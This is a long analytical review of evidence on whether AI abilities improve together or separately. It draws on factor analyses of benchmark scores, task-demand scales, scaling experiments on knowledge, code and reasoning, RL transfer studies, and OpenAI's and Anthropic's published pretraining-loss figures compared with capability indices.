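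*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a harder test on safety benchmarks, predicting the answers of models left entirely out of the fit. Its data covered 134 models and 5,055 questions. Adding a second dimension improved the prediction measure by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. With four dimensions, the formula has about 25,000 parameters to estimate from 134 models, so the case for stopping at two is reasonable even though prediction kept improving.

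### How far the assumptions determine the axes

Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the four-axis fit converged to two different sets of axes.

The lab added two assumptions to choose between the possible sets of axes. The first required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second nudged each new release in a model family above the previous one, by more if the gap between releases was longer. The first assumption alone still left two sets of axes, but with both, all ten runs agreed on one. With the same assumptions, runs of a three-axis model still disagreed.

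Most of the gain in prediction didn't depend on these assumptions. A four-axis model without them was only 107 worse than the final model, about a tenth of the gap between the final model and a single-axis model. So the data support several dimensions, but the assumptions largely determine which four axes the lab reports. A different set of axes could describe the scores nearly as well and need quite different names.

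The second assumption, that model families improve with time, is a problem for comparing rates of progress because it can create part of the trend where recent models have few scores. On the Legacy QA axis, it creates nearly all of the trend. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely have no scores from models released after mid-2024, and most of the older models already scored around 90%. The axis may exist mainly because these benchmarks are old and share the same test-takers. Missing scores similarly made benchmarks group by age in the clustering analysis of Epoch AI's data. The lab sensibly left the Legacy QA axis out of the forecasts.

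The ten runs agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs' solution, models will soon pass every human group at agentic work but are still worse than average humans at puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority solution is 60% likely to be right, because a run's result can depend on its starting point.

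### Human groups that nobody tested

The crossing dates for Fluid Intelligence and the agentic axis also depend largely on estimates of experts' ability, because the human scores needed to measure it are missing. The lab's data contain no domain expert's score on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence, so experts' position on that axis must come from the ordering assumption and their science and maths scores. The three benchmarks that define the agentic axis have no human scores at all.

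Some of the available human scores don't measure ordinary performance. The lab enters 99.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for a committee of average humans, but no committee solved the puzzles together. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the set includes only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The near-perfect score therefore reflects how the designers chose the puzzles.

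Better human data could help test the equal-rates claim, which Epoch AI's domain indices can't do. If the same people took tests on every axis, a researcher could measure how long models took to get from an average person's level to an expert's on each axis. This measure would still be imperfect, because the gap between an average person and an expert is much larger in chemistry than in visual puzzles.

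Puzzle scores have kept rising since the lab made its forecasts. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning competition entry reached 91% on ARC-AGI-2 in December, up from 24% a year earlier. Teams build these entries specifically for the puzzles, so their progress shows that developers can raise this ability without a matching gain in scientific knowledge, but it is less informative about general-purpose models.

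The test setup can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark of interactive games without stated rules, and was not one of the tests that define the Fluid Intelligence axis. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A model's position on an ability axis therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

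### Rating the tasks instead

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, defined 18 scales in advance instead of inferring abilities from correlations. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates how much a question demands on each scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unfamiliar a question is and how much work it involves.

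Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. The scale's definition therefore refers to people, but Zhou and colleagues did not test people to calibrate it. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of questions its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

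To measure a model's ability in one area, such as logical reasoning, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and find the level at which it would succeed half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, that level is 4.3. Each estimate uses only one model's answers, so adding other models to the study can't change it.

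The ratings help explain why a model can score so differently on benchmarks that researchers use to test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. GSM8K requires little reasoning and OlymMATH requires a lot, while GPQA also requires scientific knowledge. The same abilities can produce all three scores, so two "reasoning" benchmarks could follow different trends even if reasoning is still a single ability.

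Scores can also rise together because benchmarks require several abilities at once. None of the 20 benchmarks tested its intended ability across a wide range of difficulty levels without also requiring others. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation but depends heavily on finding the right details in a long text. If most benchmarks draw on several of the same abilities, their scores will correlate even if those abilities are separate, as Thomson argued about human intelligence.

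### What changes with model size

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from three families and found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, were much better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding people's minds. Some of these gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters.

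This is evidence against the equal-rates claim, because adding reasoning training should improve some abilities much more than others. But the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, so part of their advantage may come from being allowed longer answers rather than from the training.

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues also report diminishing returns to size. Nearly all abilities rose little between the second-largest and largest models in both the Llama and DeepSeek families. This slowdown may be less general than it looks. Llama's last step multiplied the parameters by only 4.5, compared with about eight for the step before, and the battery has so few questions at level 5 or above that estimates for the strongest models rely on extrapolation.

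### The case against inferred factors

The ADeLe Team argues that the results of factor analysis depend too much on which models a researcher includes. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis can't detect it. Reasoning may have been very hard to detect for this reason before some models learned to write out long chains of thought. Epoch AI's index has a related weakness because its scale depends on a changing set of models and benchmarks.

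This criticism is sound. For example, the difference between puzzles and scientific knowledge may be modest among AI models, but it becomes obvious when the sample includes humans.

The team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged. Models could all share the same jagged profile, better at science than at puzzles by human standards, and still differ mainly in overall level.

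ADeLe doesn't settle how many abilities models have either. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one but not the other. That is a reasonable way to describe tasks, but two abilities can meet this standard and still rise together in every model anyone builds. Their method for measuring an ability also allows tasks whose other demands are as high as the demand on that ability, which could make separate abilities look more alike.

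The scales do predict well. A statistical model using the ratings averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model trained on the questions' text did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. However, using only five of the 18 scales, plus a rating of how hard each answer is to guess, generally lowered the score by just 0.01 to 0.03.

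## Training experiments on knowledge, reasoning and code

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better data and methods. Researchers who train their own models can hold some of these fixed and vary the rest. They can rarely afford to do this with large models, so the results come from small ones.

DeepMind's 2021 report on Gopher compared the model with smaller ones from the same family. Greater size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning. But all the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison couldn't show whether reasoning needed more data instead of more parameters.

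### Knowledge favours parameters and code favours data

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the amount of training text. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The largest budget was about 1/200 of Chinchilla's. Within each budget, they trained larger models on less text. For each budget, a plot of loss against model size forms a U, with the best size at the bottom.

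Researchers usually draw this curve for loss on general text, but Roberts and colleagues drew one for each benchmark, using the model's loss on the correct answers. This loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, so it can show progress before the model gets any questions right.

The knowledge benchmarks included trivia questions, the parts of MMLU that depend on facts, and SQuAD, a reading test from which the researchers removed the passages so that models had to answer from memory. The code benchmarks ranged from writing short programs to completing code inside larger projects. The researchers used code as a proxy for reasoning, which they found hard to define.

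For a given amount of compute, performance on knowledge tasks was best with a larger model than was best for general text, while performance on code tasks was best with a smaller model and more data. These differences were in the same direction on all 19 test sets.

Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on nine of the test sets and then checked it on the other ten, but the two groups overlap a lot. The knowledge tests in the second group come from the same four benchmarks as those in the first, and two of its code tests are the original versions of multilingual tests in the first. SWE-bench, which is quite different from the others, favoured data so strongly that its estimated optimum fell outside the range of models tested at the lowest budgets. The researchers left it out of their averages.

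The optimum for general text also comes from earlier scaling experiments, which Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and which may have used different training data. The direct comparison between knowledge and code is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that figure.

### Changing the data mix

The standard training mix was 58% fact-rich documents and 20% code, so code may have seemed to need more data only because the models saw so little of it. To test this, Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code from about 11% to more than 80% and, separately, the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%. They trained 16 models on each mix, all at the smallest compute budget.

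The data mix explained part of the difference. As the share of code rose, the best model size for code rose too. But when the share of relevant data was equal, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The best model size for knowledge also grew faster than that for code as the share of relevant data increased.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. A model can learn a rule of syntax once and use it in every program, but knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help it with the capital of Mongolia. They could not check whether the result holds at larger budgets, because that would have required training well over 1,000 more models.

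A footnote reports that raising the share of code reduced loss on the code benchmarks by more than moving up to the next compute budget did with the standard mix. Loss on the knowledge benchmarks generally rose as code displaced other text. This matters for forecasting because a developer can trade some of one skill for a gain in another as large as a compute increase would give, without changing total FLOP.

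The choice of text for measuring loss also affects which model size looks best. Roberts and colleagues compared samples from two collections of web pages with a sample from The Stack, a collection of code. Loss on the web pages followed the knowledge benchmarks, and loss on The Stack followed the code benchmarks. At the smallest budget, the best parameter count differed between these samples by nearly 50% for some training mixes and by more than 30% for the standard mix. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%.

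Pretraining loss is an average over the test text, so it depends on what that text contains, although it is often treated as a neutral summary of how good a model is. Two developers who compare the same models on different test text could reasonably disagree about which one to scale up.

### Why the best model size depends on the skill

A simplified version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that the loss on one skill, leaving out its floor, is:

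L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Compute C is 6·N·D, so once it is fixed, choosing the number of parameters N also determines the number of tokens D, which equals C/(6N). Substituting this gives:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term, but it leaves less compute for data, so the second term grows. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·(6N/C)^β

Solving for N gives the best model size:

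N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The first factor doesn't depend on compute, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)).

If compute rises 100-fold and α and β are equal, the model should have 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much training data. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.35, it should have about 14.7 times as many parameters and 6.8 times as much data. Because β is larger, the part of the loss that depends on data falls faster, so more of the extra compute should go to model size.

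These exponents are illustrative. Roberts and colleagues found that such formulas fitted their benchmarks poorly, so they estimated the best size separately at each budget.

The formula also shows how much the split matters compared with the total. The table uses two invented skills with opposite exponents and a starting model whose size is best for both. It shows how far the loss on each skill falls when compute rises 100-fold.

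| Parameters | Data | Fact recall (α = 0.25, β = 0.35) | Coding (α = 0.35, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times more | 2 times more | 45% | 40% |
| 10 times more | 10 times more | 49% | 49% |
| 2 times more | 50 times more | 40% | 45% |

The first and last models used the same compute but have different strengths, so the same amount of compute can produce different skill profiles. Still, both skills improve a lot in every row, and even these extreme splits change the result by less than ten points. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* similarly reports that its largest model's performance was fairly robust to small changes in the split.

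Whether a skill favours parameters or data doesn't determine how quickly it improves with compute. When compute is split optimally between the two, loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is unchanged if α and β swap places. The two invented skills therefore improve at the same rate with compute, although one needs a larger model and the other needs more data. The experiments on knowledge and code show that skills need different inputs, but that is not enough to refute the claim that they improve at equal rates.

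### More evidence on code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone. Their fitted exponents were 0.485 for parameters and 0.298 for data. With those values, the best way to use 100 times as much compute is to train a model with about 5.8 times as many parameters on about 17 times as much data.

They then trained three larger runs with equal compute, at 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP:

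| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 127 | 20 | 0.257 |
| 2.3 | 341 | 150 | 0.254 |
| 1.3 | 567 | 424 | 0.259 |

The middle model did best, although it was about a third the size of the one that followed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. This supports Roberts and colleagues' result for code at a slightly larger budget. The best and worst losses differ by only about 2%, so getting the ratio wrong did not raise the loss much here either.

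*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) cites an older experiment, from 2022, that found the opposite, with the best split of compute for code slightly favouring parameters over training data. Differences between the code datasets might explain the conflicting results. Luo and colleagues attribute their result to repetition in public code, which means a model must train on many tokens to encounter anything new. A less repetitive dataset might require fewer tokens.

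Luo and colleagues' fits imply that the gap between code and ordinary text widens with compute, while Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge tasks favored larger models most strongly at low compute budgets. Neither group trained anything close to a frontier model, so it is also unclear what happens at larger scales.

Luo and colleagues also trained 234 models on mixtures of code and ordinary text. The ordinary text improved performance on code at small compute budgets but harmed it at larger ones.

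### More parameters with the same compute

Adding parameters usually means adding compute. A mixture-of-experts model largely avoids this because its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Extra experts give the model more room to store information but barely change the compute it uses per token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, found that memorisation kept improving as they added experts, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts there are, but a slightly wider ordinary model can solve them easily.

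Reasoning can get worse even as pretraining loss falls. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, pretraining loss kept falling and the models improved steadily on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school maths problems, performance improved up to a point and then declined.

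The likely reason is that the amount of text stayed fixed while the number of parameters grew. Reasoning peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, but factual recall kept improving as the ratio fell below that. This matches the pattern Cai and colleagues found in released models, where mathematics depended more on data and common sense more on model size. The finding also extends the result for code to a more direct test of reasoning.

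Pretraining loss didn't determine reasoning ability either. Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor more compute at answering time closed the gap.

This is the hardest of these pretraining experiments to reconcile with a single underlying quantity. With training compute nearly constant, adding experts improved recall but made maths worse. Developers can avoid the decline in maths by training on more text or using more experts per token. Both take more compute, so the result is compatible with all abilities improving when a developer scales up sensibly.

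### How often benchmark scores follow a predictable curve

Most of these experiments measure loss, while forecasters usually care about task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They counted scaling as predictable if a task's score formed a nearly straight line against pretraining loss after a simple transformation. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

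The other 28 tasks failed in several ways. Scores on some were too noisy or showed no trend. Scores on others stayed flat and then jumped, or rose and fell. Some tasks showed inverse scaling, in which better models get worse scores.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, had already asked researchers to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Later tests found that scores on some of these tasks rose again with even larger models. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further declines on those tasks.

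The 39% figure is easy to over-interpret, because performance on a task can improve unpredictably with compute, as when it jumps suddenly. Noise in individual tasks also doesn't rule out a shared factor that shows up in their average. Held and colleagues attribute erratic trends largely to how researchers pose and score the questions. Their MMLU trend became smoother when they changed the question format.

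Some of Lourie and colleagues' examples support this. They compared two studies that used many of the same tasks and training datasets. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in the other, and the studies gave models different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

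But better questions would not fix everything, because conclusions can also depend on the text used to measure loss, as they did in Roberts and colleagues' experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked like the better training dataset when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

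### Training one ability with reinforcement learning

Researchers can test more directly whether abilities are separate by using RL to train a model on one kind of task and then measuring its performance on other kinds.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, only on maths problems. One version used RL and earned a reward for each correct answer. Another used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, here from a larger model. These are some of the scores, in percent:

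| Benchmark | Content | Before training | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 60 | 88 | 85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 43 | 58 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 30 | 41 | 22 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 11 | 65 | 69 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69 | 70 | 42 |

RL on maths raised scores on all 12 benchmarks that Huan and colleagues used, as you would expect if reasoning were a shared ability. But the gains ranged from less than one point on IFEval to 55 on ACPBench, a planning benchmark. The planning gain may have little to do with maths. The base model's score was very low and both kinds of training raised it by a similar amount, so the training may have taught the model to give answers in a form the test could score.

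The two versions were almost equally good at maths but differed greatly in programming and following instructions. You therefore can't infer much about a model's other abilities from its maths score unless you also know how the developer trained it.

Other domains benefit less from this kind of transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran RL separately on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. Models improved at maths, code and science even when trained on another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting a program's output only when trained on the same kind of task. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

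Their explanation is that the models had already seen a lot of maths, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL could bring those abilities out, while in less familiar domains RL had to teach something new. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't test it directly. They also found that removing examples that were too easy or unreliable improved results within the training domain but harmed transfer to others. Optimising the data for one ability may therefore make progress on that ability more separate from progress on others.

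*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as RL on maths did. Performance on open-ended tasks improved only when the second model scored the answers, not when they were just checked for correctness. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters and short, single replies, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

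Even the same training data can have opposite effects on different models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on 48,000 of the maths problems from Huan and colleagues' project. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. This may be partly because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from any further training. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

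Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL training on maths, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier sample for that question, though the original model might also have used it in a larger sample.

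They argue that RL makes a model favour strategies that earned rewards in training. Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts and exhaustive search in 40%, and maths training changes this to 90% and 10%. The model will do better on tasks that suit algebra. If another task can be solved only by search, the model's success rate on it will fall from at most 40% to at most 10%, even though it can still search.

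This also makes progress depend on how many attempts a test allows. In maths, RL usually raised the share of problems that models solved on the first try but lowered the share they solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, both shares rose, from 4% to 10% on the first try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

Finally, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether RL compute predicts these gains. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of Qwen's training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were accurate for maths and for the average across benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average, so some of the apparently separate progress in coding or planning may be noise from one training run.

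## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures: same pretraining, different capability

Training compute is a poor candidate for the single factor behind AI progress because some developers get much more out of it than others. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, might be a better one. More compute, better data and more efficient algorithms all lower it, so it reflects the results of a training run as well as the compute used.

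OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this case on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's loss curve. Both pieces discuss a proposal that AI companies limit how fast they advance, with loss as one of the measures. Their figures also show that one number from pretraining can't explain capability, since some models with the same loss are more than 20 points apart on a capability index.

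### The case for loss

Pachocki argues that the separate techniques AI companies seem to have for each ability mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits to store. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in less space.

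Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in the test text, you look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative natural logs of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. The third token accounts for about three-quarters of the loss.

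This table converts the OpenAI losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into more intuitive units. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Typical probability | Bits per token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
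| 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects |

Much of any text is easy to predict, so a good part of the increase from 37% to 47% probably comes from a minority of tokens that depend on understanding the rest of the text. That could explain why the increase looks small for the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that does research mathematics.

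People who train models have relied on this measure for years. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by the OpenAI team that built the model, quotes a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's code repository. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka finds it fascinating that OpenAI's losses still correlate so well with how good the models seem in practice.

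The link between a given loss and a given ability is much weaker. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could match 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after it saw the mathematics. Equal falls in loss also need not bring equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly.

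### Testing models on private code

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The code is private, so a model can't do well by memorising it from the internet. Anthropic also uses its own code. Some code is much easier to predict than other code, so a lower loss at one company doesn't mean its model is better.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, reports that Kaplan's article says only the slopes are comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because if one company's code consists largely of routine passages that every model predicts well, its loss has less room to fall and the same improvement in a model will produce a flatter line.

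Comparisons within one company have problems too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose that a passage takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and that a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer divides the passage into 950 longer tokens, and the model predicts it no better than before, the loss becomes:

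910 / 950 = 0.96

The model would appear to have got worse. A real improvement of 5% would leave the loss at 0.91, so nobody would notice it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. Without this correction, comparisons of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with later models are less reliable than comparisons among the later models.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. All the models predict the same text, so some of the noise should cancel when you compare them. Differences of a few thousandths are still too small to conclude much from.

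Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than it improved them overall. This is a serious concern because Roberts and colleagues lowered loss on code more by adding code to the training mix than by increasing compute to the next budget they tested.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

The table below lists the losses with two capability indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and AECI, Anthropic's internal version of it. The losses and AECI values are from Kaplan's article, as reported by oaoage, and the ECI values in the last column are Epoch AI's public figures. The two indices have different scales, so values should only be compared within a column. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

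| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 AECI points apart. The matching loss suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a very similar one. If so, the comparison is close to an experiment, because pretraining stayed the same while the rest of the recipe changed.

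GPT-4.5 further strengthens the case against loss as the only factor. It has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, so it would be the most capable if only loss mattered. It beats GPT-4o by 10 points, as expected from Pachocki's argument, but it is 5.5 points behind o1 and 12 behind o3.

The capability gap between o1 and o3 is also too large for the difference in loss to explain. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss from o1 to o3 would correspond to a gain of less than one point, but the actual gain was 6.5 points.

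AECI values can change between launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that the older models' values all shifted slightly. The decimals therefore mean little, and it is best to compare values that Anthropic published together. But the four OpenAI models rank in the same order on the public ECI, with similar gaps, so the main result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

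thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss also barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Those models score 126.2 and 153.3 on the public index. The tokenizer problem could be hiding some pretraining improvement between them. It shouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which also have similar losses but score 21 points apart.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

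Loss doesn't reflect gains from RL because developers measure it on the base model, before RL begins. It also doesn't reflect gains from reasoning before answering. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to each next token in an existing text, so the model has no chance to work anything out first.

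RL and compute at answer time are therefore further inputs to capability. The table can't separate their effects, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in both. OpenAI used RL to train o1 to write out long chains of reasoning, and that training would help much less if the model had to answer immediately. Further training may also matter by itself, since Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three AECI points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI classifies both as non-reasoning models. But the difference is small, and the 90% interval for 3.6 on the public index includes the score of 3.5.

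Pachocki could reply that RL only draws on what pretraining has already put into a model. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply that knowledge. On this view, loss limits what a model could do, and RL determines how close it gets to that limit. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this view fairly well, since the best scores that developers reached after further training rose with pretraining compute.

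That may be right, but a limit is not much help to a forecaster who doesn't know how far below it current models are. In 2023, nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's loss that OpenAI's models would gain 27 index points while their loss changed little.

None of this shows that separate abilities diverge, because AECI is itself a single number. Suppose that capability depends on pretraining and RL like this:

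capability = pretraining contribution + RL contribution

One general factor can have two inputs. If every benchmark score depends only on their total, scores on all benchmarks will still rise and fall together. Kaplan's figures show that loss alone does not determine the general factor, but they are compatible with a general factor that accounts perfectly for models' benchmark scores.

Testing whether abilities diverge requires a separate score for each one. Lee gives a recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. Astra's maths index is a record 170, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. This reversal isn't visible in the general index alone. However, the gaps are only two or three points, and the leading models' intervals on the general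 index have been more than five points wide, so the example is suggestive at best.

RL could well cause such differences. In experiments, Huan and colleagues found that RL on maths improved some abilities far more than others. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures contain no evidence about whether it does.

### How much loss explains in open models

Comparing a few pairs of models shows that loss is not enough, but not how much of progress it leaves out. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this for 19 open reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and their base models are public, so anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov fitted this equation:

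ECI = a + b · loss + c · release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The most capable open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so about half of that progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

This is better evidence for Pachocki's position than for the view that loss no longer matters. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in ECI, and the other half of the yearly gain was associated with falling loss.

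Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text barely changed the result. This makes Ord's concern about code less worrying in general, although Ivanov couldn't check it for OpenAI's models.

The equation doesn't show what caused the gains at equal loss. Release date stands in for everything other than loss that improved over time, including RL, fine-tuning data and the length of models' reasoning. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the large jump that came with the switch to reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

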